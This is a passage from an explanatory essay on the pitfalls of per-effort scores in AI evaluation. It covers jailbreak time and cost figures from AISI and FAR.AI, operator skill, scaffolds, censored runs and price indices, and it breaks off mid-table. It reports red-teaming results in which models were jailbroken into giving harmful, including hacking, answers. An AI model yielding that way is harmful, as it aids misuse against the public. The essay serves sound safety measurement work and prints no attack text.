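# Confounders in per-effort AI capability scores: operator skill, elicitation tools and drift over time

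## What a per-effort score measures and what can distort it

AI developers and outside groups, such as government institutes, test models to learn what they can do and how well their safeguards hold. Many of these tests report a plain success rate, which is the share of tasks a model solved or forbidden requests it answered. A per-effort score relates that result to the effort used to get it, measured in hours, attempts, tokens (the fragments of text a language model reads and writes), computation or money. Examples include the expert hours needed to break a safeguard and the dollars spent per solved task.

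Measuring effort matters because it can distinguish between systems that have the same success rate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has examined. A jailbreak gets a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across a range of such requests. All these systems fail a yes-or-no test, but the hours needed to find a jailbreak differ widely between them. Those hours also depend on the testers' skills and software, so a change in either will change a model's score even if the model stays the same.

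### Yield scores and resistance scores

A yield score counts successes per unit of effort, so a higher value means more was achieved for the same effort. It suits questions about ability and return, such as how many tasks a model solves per million tokens or how many flaws a team finds in an hour. A resistance score measures the effort needed for a first success, so a higher value means a better-defended system. It suits questions about deterrence, such as whether an attack would take more effort than a given attacker is likely to spend.

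The same measurement can give a yield score for a model or a resistance score for its target. AISI built a simulated company network, had AI models try to take control of part of it, and recorded the time and money each solve took. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168, and the earlier GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. The yield score is therefore about six solves per thousand dollars for the newer model and a little over two for the older one. If AISI instead kept one model and hardened the network, the dollars per solve would be a resistance score for the network. The even older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and runs that end before success (censored runs) give only a lower bound on the effort required.

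*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives an unusually explicit definition of its resistance score. The score is the expected number of dollars an attacker spends before finding a jailbreak that works on at least a set fraction of the requests in a domain. The attacker is assumed to work through a pool of candidate jailbreaks one at a time, run a cheap screen on each, pay for a full check only on those that look promising, and stop at the first that passes. A safeguard counts as weak below $500 and strong above $5,000. The paper also computes the score for an attacker who skips the cheap screen, which is useful because it shows that the score depends on the attacker as well as the system.

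Resistance can also be measured as a curve. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) records which attempt first succeeded for each harmful aim, and plots the probability of at least one success against the number of attempts. The area under this curve, up to a fixed budget, summarises how early the model gave way. Two models can have the same success rate after the full budget even if one gave way at the second attempt and the other near the last, but the first will have a larger area under its curve.

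### The relation behind the ratio

Both kinds of score rest on one simple relation:

**expected successes = effort × efficiency of operator and tools × quantity of interest**

The operator is the person, team or automated attacker that runs the test. Depending on the question, the quantity of interest may be a model's ability at a class of tasks or a system's exposure, meaning roughly how many findable flaws it has. Dividing both sides by effort gives the yield score, which equals efficiency times the quantity of interest. For a resistance score, if the chance of success is the same in every hour of searching, the average wait for a first success is one divided by the product of efficiency and exposure.

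A raw ratio therefore tracks what it is meant to measure only while the testers' efficiency stays constant. If the testers become twice as efficient, a yield score doubles and a resistance score halves, even though the system hasn't changed. As testers improve, a yield score makes a model's flaws look more numerous, while a resistance score hides real progress in its defences.

Fisheries scientists have used the same relation for decades. They cannot count the fish in the sea, so they use catch per unit of effort (CPUE) as an index of the stock. ICCAT, the international commission for Atlantic tuna, writes it as CPUE = q × N, where N is the number of fish and q, the "catchability", is the constant that links N to CPUE. ICCAT lists the formula's strong assumptions, including that q is the same under all fishing conditions and does not vary with N.

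Applying this to AI is only an analogy, because a caught fish leaves the sea, whereas a published flaw remains available to everyone until the developer fixes it. But both assumptions have counterparts in AI testing. Testers differ in skill, which breaks the first assumption. The second fails when, for example, a scaffold (the software around a model that lets it use tools and act in many steps) helps a strong model more than a weak one, because efficiency then depends on the capability being measured.

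The raw ratio can change a lot even when the model does not. Suppose a company has experts and novices look for flaws in one model over two quarters. Experts find 0.5 flaws an hour and novices 0.1 in both quarters, but the company changes the mix of experts and novices in the second.

| | Expert hours | Novice hours | Flaws found | Flaws per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 25 | 75 | 12.5 + 7.5 = 20 | 0.2 |
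| Second quarter | 75 | 25 | 37.5 + 2.5 = 40 | 0.4 |

The yield score doubles, even though no individual tester got better. A manager who saw only the last column might wrongly conclude that the model had become twice as leaky or that the red team (the people who attack a system to test it) had doubled its skill.

The result depends on the averaging method. Adding up all flaws and dividing by all hours, as the table does, gives more weight to the group with more hours. If the company instead averages the two groups' rates with equal weight, it gets (0.5 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.3 in both quarters, and the false doubling disappears. Equal weights are an arbitrary choice, and others would work as well if they stayed the same in both quarters. ICCAT warns of a related problem using the example of two hauls, one of 1 fish for 1 unit of effort and one of 100 fish for 2 units. The average of the two ratios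 is 25.5, while the ratio of the totals is about 33.7. An evaluator who has kept only the totals can calculate only the second figure.

### Ten minutes against seven hours

The best-known resistance figures for AI safeguards come from AISI, which compared two unnamed leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert tested each system for a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes of expert time on the first system and over 7 hours on the second, a ratio that AISI gives as "~40x". The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

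The two times cover different work, though. On the first system, the tester applied a vulnerability that was already public, so the 10 minutes leave out the work of whoever devised the attack. Davies (2025), head of the AISI team that ran the tests, adds in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the team knew the attack beforehand. On the second system, the testers had to invent a new attack, and the 7 hours include that work. The first system might also have taken hours to break if nobody had published the attack.

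The comparison is defensible if the score is meant to measure how long an informed attacker would need. Real attackers also read what others publish, so a system that falls to a public attack in 10 minutes is badly exposed that day, whatever the attack's history. But the ratio doesn't show that the defences are forty times stronger. A developer could move a system from minutes to hours by blocking one published attack and changing nothing else, which would be a real but much narrower improvement.

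Some of the error is probably in the opposite direction. In the same talk, Davies says that whenever defenders make progress, his team comes up with more sophisticated attacks. If the testers were better equipped when they tested the second system, the team as it was six months earlier would have needed more than 7 hours. Nobody can work out the net effect from the published figures.

Chance can also distort the ratio. Each figure comes from one search by one team, and the smaller one is so short that a few minutes would change the ratio substantially. A first search of 20 minutes would have given a ratio of about 21, and one of 5 minutes about 84. If the chance of success is the same in every minute, which is a crude assumption, the length of a single search is a poor guide to the average. Two equally well-defended systems would then show a gap of 42 times or more in this direction about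 once in 43 comparisons. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the size of the difference is very uncertain, since the same assumption gives a 95% interval for the true ratio of roughly 1.1 to 1,600.

Davies himself calls time-to-attack "a pretty rough metric", and AISI says that safeguard progress can look rapid or very muted depending on the systems and request categories one picks. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, omits these caveats. It describes an increase from minutes to several hours "between model generations" and calls it "a roughly 40-fold improvement", presenting a ratio of two search times on two anonymous systems as a rate of progress.

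### Why a third figure does not make a series

In May 2026 The Indian Express reported that the same AISI team had broken the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. The figure matches one in the GPT-5.5 system card (the safety document that accompanies a release), which OpenAI published in April. The three times, 10 minutes, 7 hours and 6 hours, are not comparable, so they don't show a large improvement in safeguards followed by a slight decline.

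The first two tests used requests about biology, while the third used requests about cyberattacks. Davies reports that, on a single model, his team needed about 5 hours for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. The category of request alone can therefore change the score by a factor of 30, which is most of the gap between the two systems in the original comparison. He also reports a range of 30 minutes to 5 hours across the latest models from different providers. Because AISI has not named its two systems, readers cannot tell whether GPT-5.5 belongs to the same model line as either.

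The success criterion also differed between the tests. In the biological tests, an attack counted as successful if it achieved a high rate of compliance with harmful requests. The GPT-5.5 attack drew forbidden content on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had supplied, including in settings where the model acts over many turns. Six hours to meet a stricter criterion may indicate a weaker defence than seven hours to meet a looser one, or the criteria may be similar enough that the difference doesn't matter. OpenAI also updated the safeguards after the test, so the six-hour figure applies to an earlier version, and a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final one.

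Per-effort scores also depend on how much access testers have. When AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, let it read the reasoning of the internal monitoring models, and switched off some protections on request. A tester with this access will usually need fewer hours than an outsider, so those hours are comparable with little except hours spent under the same access.

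### Operators, tools, drift, and the limits of more data

A nuisance factor is anything that affects a score other than what the score is meant to measure. It becomes a confounder when it differs systematically between the models or dates being compared. Three confounders matter most for per-effort scores.

The first distortion is operator skill, which varies between people and grows over time. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5.6 system card that its outside red-teamers do not start from scratch with each release and that many build up knowledge and techniques over time. Newer models are therefore tested by more practised red-teamers than older models were.

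Tools can affect a per-effort score as much as operator skill does. After AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one model, the new version reached a 25% success rate on a set of cyber tasks with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised scaffold had needed. At that success rate, successes per million tokens rose almost eightfold with no change to the model. Getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, budgets and scaffolds is called elicitation. Help Net Security reports that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could also have improved the results of the network test.

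Drift is a change over time in operators, tools, tasks or scoring that moves the score while the model's ability stays the same. Fisheries scientists call one form of it "technical creep", in which a vessel's fishing power slowly increases as its captain and equipment improve. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave its private testers what it calls unprecedented access to the internals of its safeguards. If the testers took fewer hours to find a first jailbreak than they did for the previous release, the wider access could explain some or all of the drop.

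Testing models under the same conditions removes these differences within a comparison. FAR.AI tested four models this way in July 2026, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. Those four results are far easier to compare than AISI's pair. Repeating the test a year later with better attack software would again mix the two sources of change.

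More testing reduces random noise but not confounding. Noise is the scatter that remains when one repeats a test under the same conditions, and four times as many independent runs halve the standard error. Confounding biases every run in the same direction, so averaging more runs does not remove it. In the staffing example, the true ratio is 1, but finding 20 flaws and then 40 gives a ratio of 2, with a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 3.4 if the counts follow a Poisson distribution. With ten times the hours and the same staffing, the company would spend thousands of dollars more on wages and find 200 flaws and then 400. The interval would narrow to about 1.7 to 2.4, around the same wrong ratio.

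Fisheries managers face this choice between noise and bias when they decide how much to rely on research surveys. A survey vessel makes few hauls, so its index is usually noisier than one from a large commercial fleet, but changes in commercial gear do not affect it if the crew follows a documented procedure. ICCAT adds that surveys have their own biases, and that using a survey to track change over time assumes those biases stay constant. For an evaluator who wants to measure a trend, a modest test repeated under fixed conditions may be more useful than many more hours of work by whichever operators were available, using that year's tools.

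## Choosing the unit of effort and recording it

Evaluators have to decide what counts as effort before they can hold operators and tools constant. Reliability engineers have an easier choice, because they can usually measure how long a machine runs before it fails. Running time is a poor measure of security, because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) proposed using the attacker's effort instead, with the effort spent before the next breach as the counterpart of time to failure.

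An attacker's effort can cover money, elapsed time and experience, including anything learned by practising on a different system. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* adds education, computing time and working hours. Combining all of these into one number requires deciding how many hours of computing equal an hour of a specialist's time, and any such weights would be arbitrary. It's more practical to pick one unit for the headline score and log the others separately.

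### Six units

| Unit | What it captures | What it hides | When its meaning changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active expert hours | Skilled human attention | Skill, earlier preparation, machine work | Testers automate part of the search |
| Elapsed time | How soon a result arrives | How many people and machines work in parallel | The team adds parallel runs, or the provider slows its service |
| Attempts | The number of chances to succeed | The length and cost of each chance | One message becomes a long run with tools |
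| Tokens | The amount of text the model processes | The model's size and the human work | A new model splits text differently or reasons at greater length |
| Computation | Machine work across models of different sizes | Human work; outsiders can rarely calculate it for closed models | Hardware starts using cheaper, less precise arithmetic |
| Money | All paid inputs on one scale | The quantities behind the total, and any discounts | Prices change |

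Changing the method can raise the effort measured in one of these units and lower it in another. Suppose a tester who writes 10 prompts an hour needs 20 hours, or 200 prompts, to break a safeguard. She then switches to a program that sends 1,000 cruder prompts an hour and succeeds after 2 hours and 2,000 prompts. The same safeguard now looks ten times weaker when measured in expert hours and ten times stronger when measured in attempts.

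Researchers need to define an attempt even within one project. In the main test of the *AI Security Leaderboard*, an attempt is one message plus any scripted follow-ups. For a baseline without jailbreaks, FAR.AI sent each request ten times and counted the model as compliant if any reply complied.

Tokens also come in several kinds. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it costs to run models on standard tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, they could ignore cached tokens, which the provider has already processed and re-reads at a discount. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, cached tokens made up a significant part of the cost, so leaving them out would make the total much too low.

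Expert hours also don't show when a breach will happen. Twenty hours may be half a week for one attacker or an afternoon for a team that can divide the work. Littlewood and colleagues therefore separate the link between effort and breaches from the amount of effort attackers put in over time, which depends on the setting and is hard to find out.

### Adjusting money for prices

A dollar buys different amounts of labour and computing in different years. Current prices need no adjustment if the evaluator wants to know what an attacker can afford today. To find out whether models achieve more with the same resources, the evaluator has to remove the effect of changes in the prices of those resources. Most published price trends for AI don't measure those changes.

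Gundlach and colleagues fitted a regression in which the logarithm of the cost of running a benchmark depends on the score and the date. The date term gives the yearly change in the price of reaching a fixed score. Among the models that offered the best value, that price fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. Developers hardly ever changed the token price of an existing proprietary model (the dataset contains only one case), so a given score became cheaper largely because newer models could reach it at lower cost. After correcting for hardware prices and considering only models that anyone can run, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms, which is the kind of progress that a per-effort score should reveal.

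Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compares the two kinds of price change from January 2025 to July 2026. List prices of the same models, tracked monthly, fell by about 7% a year. An index that holds estimated capability constant fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). The average list price of the models on sale rose slightly over the period, so the whole 40% comes from new models that offer more capability at similar prices.

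Suppose models solve 10 tasks per $100 in one year and 50 per $100 the next. The table shows the second figure converted to first-year prices using each type of index.

| Index | Yearly price change | Second-year tasks per $100 at first-year prices | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 5.0 times |
| Same models' tokens (Zhu) | −7% | 47 | 4.7 times |
| Constant capability (Zhu) | −40% | 30 | 3.0 times |
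| Fixed benchmark score (Gundlach and colleagues, lower figure) | −80% | 10 | None |

A fivefold improvement disappears in the last row because the index already includes it. Only the calculation in the second row removes what the evaluator wants to remove.

Flaws in the underlying benchmarks also affect a capability-adjusted index. Zhu removed six benchmarks that showed signs of leaking into training data. The models' ranking hardly changed (rank correlation of 0.998), but the yearly fall in log price shrank from 0.75 to 0.35 under one standard treatment of measurement error.

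The simplest method is to log the quantity of each input and value every run from one dated price list. If a model came out after that date, the evaluator can use its launch price, corrected for the change in same-model prices between the two dates. Labour and rented machines need separate corrections, because wages usually rise while hardware performance gets cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the cost of a fixed amount of hardware performance falls by 30% a year. The log should also name the seller, since Zhu found one model with three different prices on its release day.

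### Three kinds of outcome, and when they can be compared

Evaluators can count successes per unit of effort, record whether a run succeeded within a fixed budget, or measure the effort to the first success. When the success rate is constant, all three outcomes depend only on that rate, so evaluators can convert between them. For example, at 0.05 successes an hour, the mean time to first success is 20 hours, and a 60-hour test should yield 3 successes on average, with a 95% chance of at least one. If the rate varies, converting one outcome into another also requires knowing how it varies.

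Counting successes can overstate how much a tester has found. Littlewood and colleagues point out that some vulnerabilities, once breached, allow many further breaches with little extra effort. A tester who finds one hole and uses it twenty times would record twenty successes for a single discovery. They therefore count only the first breach through each vulnerability when defining effort to breach.

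Tests of safeguards most often measure success within a fixed budget, reported as the attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of these rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them. They liken the problem to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. A larger sample would not help, because the two numbers estimate different things.

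Their proposed test has two parts. *Conceptual coherence* requires that the underlying quantities be worth comparing, which means stating the rule for success, the population of harmful requests and the attacker's conditions. Those conditions include the attacker's budget, so the success rate after one try and the rate after fifty are different quantities, just as two-year and three-year survival rates are. *Measurement validity* requires that the observed rates be good estimates of the underlying quantities.

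The average success rate after one try isn't enough to work out the rate after many. A model that always answers the same 40 out of 100 harmful prompts and always refuses the other 60 has a success rate of 40% after either one try or fifty. If a model instead has a 40% chance of answering each prompt on every try, its success rate rises from 40% after one try to almost 100% after fifty. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this in a real model. When they raised its temperature, a setting that makes replies more random, the average one-try rate stayed mostly flat until the highest settings, but the chances of success on individual prompts became much more spread out.

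The judge that scores successes can also distort a comparison. FAR.AI checked its automated judge against human labels and found it missed 11% of successful attacks in the cyber domain and 33% in biology. If a jailbreak worked on every biological request and the judge missed a third of the successes, the jailbreak would score 67% and fail FAR.AI's 75% bar. The misses can't be spread that evenly, since ten biological jailbreaks passed on an older model, Grok 4.3. The 33% also comes from a small sample. FAR.AI argues that the judge's errors don't affect comparisons between models, which is plausible, but the argument doesn't extend to comparisons between domains.

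### Runs that end without success

A censored run still puts an upper bound on the success rate. Suppose a team searches for 60 hours and finds nothing. If successes arrive at a constant rate of λ an hour, the chance of this result is e^(−60λ). Setting that chance to 5% gives λ ≈ 3/60 = 0.05 an hour, the 95% upper bound on the rate. The expected time to a first success is then at least 1/0.05 = 20 hours.

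A 60-hour search that finds nothing supports a lower bound of only 20 hours on the mean time to success, at about 95% confidence, because a system with a mean of 20 hours would survive such a search about one time in twenty. In general, dividing 3 by the total effort gives the upper bound on the success rate per unit of effort, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Censored runs, which stop without success, must stay in the data even when other runs succeed. For example, suppose three of five runs succeeded after 5, 12 and 20 hours, and the other two stopped without success after 10 and 30. Averaging only the successes gives 12.3 hours, and treating the two stops as successes gives 15.4. If the rate of success per hour is constant, the correct estimate of the mean time to success is the total hours divided by the number of successes, or 77/3 = 25.7 hours. The first two methods make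 the system look much weaker than it is, and the error grows as defences improve and more runs end without success.

All of this assumes that the reason for stopping was unrelated to the chance of success. A run that stops because the contract allowed 30 hours meets the assumption. If a tester stops because she has run out of ideas, her next hour would probably have been less productive than her earlier ones, so the formula gives too short a time.

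### FAR.AI's dollar estimate, step by step

FAR.AI's July 2026 test combines most of these issues. A random search over 1,000 combinations of known jailbreak techniques found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one of five domains. Dividing the money spent by the number found gives the headline figures of about $58 and $278 per jailbreak. These figures are the inverse of yield, and they describe costs for an attacker who wants many jailbreaks.

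Most attackers need only one, so FAR.AI's resistance score estimates the cost of the first. FAR.AI did not run the screen-and-check attacker behind that score. It calculated the cost from the success rates it had observed, separately for each model and domain:

1. Find the average price of one attempt from the tokens used and the provider's prices.
2. Screen each candidate on 8 requests and keep it if at least 4 succeed.
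3. Test each survivor on 103 requests in total, including the first 8, and accept it if at least 75% succeed. FAR.AI took the figure of 103 from a standard formula for telling a true rate of 85% from one of 75%, with a 5% risk of accepting the weaker candidate and an 80% chance of accepting the stronger one. Those error rates would need a stricter pass mark, since a candidate whose true rate is exactly 75% reaches the 75% mark about half the time.
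4. Calculate the average number of attempts per candidate, which is 8 plus 95 times the share that survive the screen.
5. Divide the number of candidates by the number expected to pass both stages, which gives the average number of candidates the attacker works through.
6. Multiply these three quantities together, and then by a correction for near-duplicate successes.

With invented numbers, suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, 5% of candidates survive the screen, and 20 of 1,000 are expected to pass both stages. The attacker makes 12.75 attempts on each of 50 candidates, which costs about $64. A duplicate correction of 2 doubles this to about $128.

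The correction compares the techniques used in the successful jailbreaks. For ten equally strong jailbreaks, the factor is 1 if they have no techniques in common apart from any that every candidate uses, 5.5 if each pair shares half of the techniques that either one uses, and 10 if they are all copies of one idea. FAR.AI reasons that ten variations on one idea amount to a single weakness, which is harder to find than ten unrelated ones.

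That reasoning doesn't quite fit the attacker in the calculation. The attacker draws candidates at random from a fixed pool and is as likely to hit one of ten near-copies as one of ten unrelated jailbreaks, so the expected number of draws is the same. The correction makes more sense as a measure of how easily the developer could respond, since blocking the shared idea would stop all ten near-copies.

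By this method, the first universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 in four of the five domains, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A less efficient attacker, who skips the screen, pays $719 to $954 for Grok, which moves the same safeguards from FAR.AI's "weak" band to its "moderate" one. The models ranked the same under every parameter setting that FAR.AI tried, but the ranking of domains depends on the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak by simple division, but by the step-by-step method cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where Grok was jailbroken.

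The search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in any domain, nor for the other two models in biology. For these cases, FAR.AI uses the rule of three to report a lower bound of $14,200. This is a bound on the average cost of finding a jailbreak, but FAR.AI interprets it as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence, if a jailbreak exists. If the true average were exactly $14,200 and the chance of success stayed constant, about 63% of attackers would succeed before spending that much. The bound is also the same for every model and domain without a success, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to jailbreak.

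All the dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and they cover only payments for model use. They exclude the wages of the people who built the toolkit. They also exclude the value of expertise, even though FAR.AI found that an expert who chose the combinations got far more jailbreaks than random search did. FAR.AI describes the figures as a relative measure of difficulty.

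### Why returns are rarely proportional to effort

The rule of three and the simple average both assume that every hour is as likely to produce a breach as the last. Littlewood and colleagues describe this assumption with a hazard rate, the chance of a breach in the next small unit of effort if none has occurred so far. A constant rate is often reasonable for accidental software failures, but an attacker learns about the system, gives up on failed approaches and invents new ones.

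These habits change the rate in different directions. An attacker who tries 1,000 possible passwords without repeating any has a 1 in 1,000 chance on the first guess and a 1 in 100 chance after 900 failures, so the rate rises. If an attacker works through a list of known tricks, starting with the best, the rate falls. Jonsson, Andersson and Asmussen, in *An Attempt to Quantitative Modelling of Behavioural Security*, call varying rates the normal case in security, because attacks involve planning and strategy. Pooling data from different systems can also make the rate fall. If half the systems in a dataset are easy to break and half are hard, the easy ones are broken first, and almost all the later hours are spent on the hard ones.

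Experiments with human attackers suggest a rough order to these changes. In *Security intrusion process* (1997), undergraduates attacked a networked computer system while researchers continuously recorded their actions. In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (1997), Jonsson and Olovsson drew on such experiments to propose three phases. Attackers have little success while they learn about the system, much more while they apply standard attacks, and little again once they have to invent new ones. Within the standard phase, the times between breaches were consistent with a constant rate.

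Suppose a team spends 10 hours learning with no successes, then 30 hours on standard attacks at 0.2 successes an hour, then 20 hours on new attacks at 0.02 an hour. Its running yield score is as follows.

| Hours spent | Expected successes | Successes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 6 | 0.15 |
| 60 | 6.4 | 0.11 |

The same team testing the same system can get any score from 0 to 0.15, depending on when the test ends. If the team stops after 20 hours on one model and 40 on another, the second will seem 50% leakier even if the two models are identical.

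The phases also affect how to interpret a run with no successes. If the first 20 of the 60 hours went to learning, only 40 hours tested the system, so the upper bound on the rate rises from 0.05 to 0.075 successes per hour. The expected time to success is then at least 13 hours after the learning phase, or 33 hours in total.

Students attacking a 1990s network are a poor guide to how long each phase lasts for today's red teams. The order of the phases is still plausible for human testers, who also need time to get to know a model and have published attacks to try first. It shouldn't apply to FAR.AI's random search, which draws from a fixed pool and doesn't adjust after failures. For that search, a constant chance of success per candidate is a good approximation until much of the pool has been tried. A cost ratio is therefore safer for a simple automated attacker than for a human expert.

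### Curves and the run log

A single ratio depends on where the test stopped, so it's better to report the score at every budget up to the limit. For a resistance test, the curve shows the share of runs that have succeeded by each level of effort. In the earlier example, one of the five runs succeeded by 5 hours, so the curve rises to 20%. One run then stopped early, and one of the three still going succeeded at 12 hours, so the curve rises by a third of the remaining 80%, to 47%. At 20 hours, one of the last two succeeded, and the curve reaches 73%. The Kaplan–Meier method used here includes the censored runs without assuming a constant rate, although five runs give only a rough curve.

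For ability tests, the curve plots the share of tasks solved against tokens or money, as in AISI's scaffold test at several token limits. A model that leads at $1 per task may trail at $100, and testing at a single budget would hide this. Budgets also affect trends, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they tracked the best score available under different price caps. On GPQA Diamond, progress under the lower caps levelled off while the uncapped record kept rising. But on SWE-bench Verified and competition mathematics problems, scores improved at similar speeds under every cap. The cost of running the record-holding models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, so an evaluator who keeps the same dollar limit may cut off newer models long before they reach their best score.

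Nobody can draw these curves afterwards from totals alone. Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues, in *On measurement of operational security*, ran a pilot experiment just to find out whether such data could feasibly be collected. Missing records limited Zhu's study. Zhu had only one measurement of tokens per task for each model, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months. As a result, the study could not establish whether the quality-adjusted price of a completed task had risen or fallen.

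An evaluator should log the following for every run, including the failures.

| Field | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, reasoning setting, output limit and active safeguards | Gundlach and colleagues had to drop results that did not specify the model version |
| Operator code, relevant experience and level of access | Hours from different people are not interchangeable |
| Scaffold and tool versions, and the attacks known at the start | Earlier work by others can shorten the search |
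| Task set, success rule and judge version | A stricter judge lowers the score |
| Planned budget, start and end times, and number of parallel runs | Elapsed time means little without them |
| Active human hours, split into learning, known attacks and new attacks | The success rate differs between phases |
| Number of attempts, and what counts as one | One message and one long run with tools are different units |
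| Input, output, reasoning and cached tokens, counted separately | Each kind can have its own price |
| Machine type and hours | These allow an estimate of computation |
| Price of each input, with seller and date | The evaluator can later value all runs from one price list |
| Effort spent at each success, and the flaw or technique behind it | This gives the curve and exposes near-duplicates |
| Reason for stopping | A spent budget and a lack of ideas call for different treatment |

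## Separating operator skill from the system under test

A run log records which operator tested a system, but not how much the choice of operator affected the score. An evaluator can measure that effect only when several operators attack the same systems under the same rules.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports data of this kind, collected at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to try to get a chatbot to say harmful things in short conversations, which produced 38,961 attacks. The chatbot ran on one of twelve models, which combined three sizes with four kinds of safety treatment, one of them minimal. The researchers assigned models at random and didn't tell the workers which one they faced. The models are long obsolete, but the data on the attackers is still useful.

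An automated scorer rated each conversation by the chatbot's most harmful reply. Ganguli and colleagues then estimated each worker's effectiveness, with a 95% interval, using a mixed-effects model, a regression that here treats the workers as draws from a common distribution. Some workers were particularly good at drawing out harmful replies. About 50 people produced some 80% of the attacks. The main findings held after they adjusted the regression for who carried out each attack, probably because random assignment had already spread strong and weak attackers across the models.

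The random assignment can't have covered all twelve models from the start, though. Anthropic built six of them using data from attacks on an earlier one, so some workers may have had months of practice before they attacked the newer models. The regression didn't control for date. Extra practice would make the newer models look easier to attack than they were, so it doesn't undermine the finding that some of them were harder.

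The workers also rated their own success from 0 to 4. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations, agreement was low (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). A worker who rates generously will look skilled, so someone other than the operator should judge success. Anthropic paid most workers a fixed amount per five conversations, and some reused one template with small changes to get through more of them. Their low-quality attacks may reflect the pay scheme more than their skill.

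### One expert against random search

FAR.AI's jailbreak test measures what one skilled person adds. The random search described earlier drew 1,000 combinations of known techniques. According to the *AI Security Leaderboard*, one experienced red-teamer also assembled 500 combinations by hand from the same techniques, without tailoring them to any model. FAR.AI ran all 1,500 on every model, so the right denominators are 1,000 for the random search and 500 for the red-teamer, even though only the combinations that passed a first screen went on to the full test.

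| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) |
| Expert | 385 of 500 (77.0%) | 231 of 500 (46.2%) |
| Difference in success rates | 70.7 points | 44.4 points |
| Ratio of success rates | 12.2 | 25.7 |
| Ratio of odds | 49.8 | 46.8 |

FAR.AI says that the expert found roughly ten times as many jailbreaks. This figure compares raw counts, which differ by factors of 6 and 13. The expert had half as many candidates, so the success rates differ by factors of about 12 and 26.

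The odds in the last row are successes divided by failures. On Grok, the expert's odds were 385/115 = 3.35 and those of random search were 63/937 = 0.067, a ratio of about 50. Whether skill had the same effect on both models depends on the scale. Skill helped more on Grok when measured in percentage points, about twice as much on Gemini when measured as a ratio of success rates, and about equally on both when measured as a ratio of odds. The results differ by scale partly because success rates can't exceed 100%. Random search already succeeded 6.3% of the time on Grok, so no expert could have beaten it by more than a factor of 16, whereas the limit on Gemini was a factor of 56.

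The comparison between the two systems also depends on whether it uses success rates or odds. Random search jailbreaks Grok 3.5 times as often as Gemini, but the expert does so only 1.7 times as often. The corresponding odds ratios are 3.7 and 3.9. Operator and system therefore interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other, strongly in success rates but hardly at all in odds. The simple relation behind per-effort scores assumes that a better operator multiplies the yield by the same factor on every system. This assumption is more plausible when successes are rare, because odds and success rates are then almost the same.

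Two models aren't enough to show that odds are always the better scale. Even if every candidate were an independent trial, chance alone could make the odds ratio on one model about 0.6 to 1.9 times that on the other. Neither the expert nor random search found a universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the size of the expert's advantage is known only for the weaker systems.

The expert's skill seems mostly to have made attacks on the same weak points more successful. Across ten model-domain pairs, the expert's success rates ranked in nearly the same order as those of random search (a rank correlation of 0.93), which is reassuring if only the ranking matters. The size of the expert's advantage is much less certain, because another expert might have done far better or worse. FAR.AI's intervals account for chance among the candidates but not for the choice of expert. They are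 also based on candidates rather than hours, so they leave out the time the expert spent choosing combinations.

### The briefing is part of the operator

The wording of an operator's instructions can change what the operator finds. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Their instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. Some defined harm in detail, while others didn't specify what would count as a harmful reply.

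To measure the effect, Feffer and colleagues took five real sets of instructions for human testers, including the one Ganguli and colleagues used. They rewrote each set for three kinds of harm and three levels of detail about that harm, then gave the resulting 45 briefs to the same AI attacker. The attacker produced 100 attacks per brief and ran them against each of five models. Of these 22,500 simulated attacks, 20,812 gave usable results.

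| Feature of the brief | Share of attacks that succeeded |
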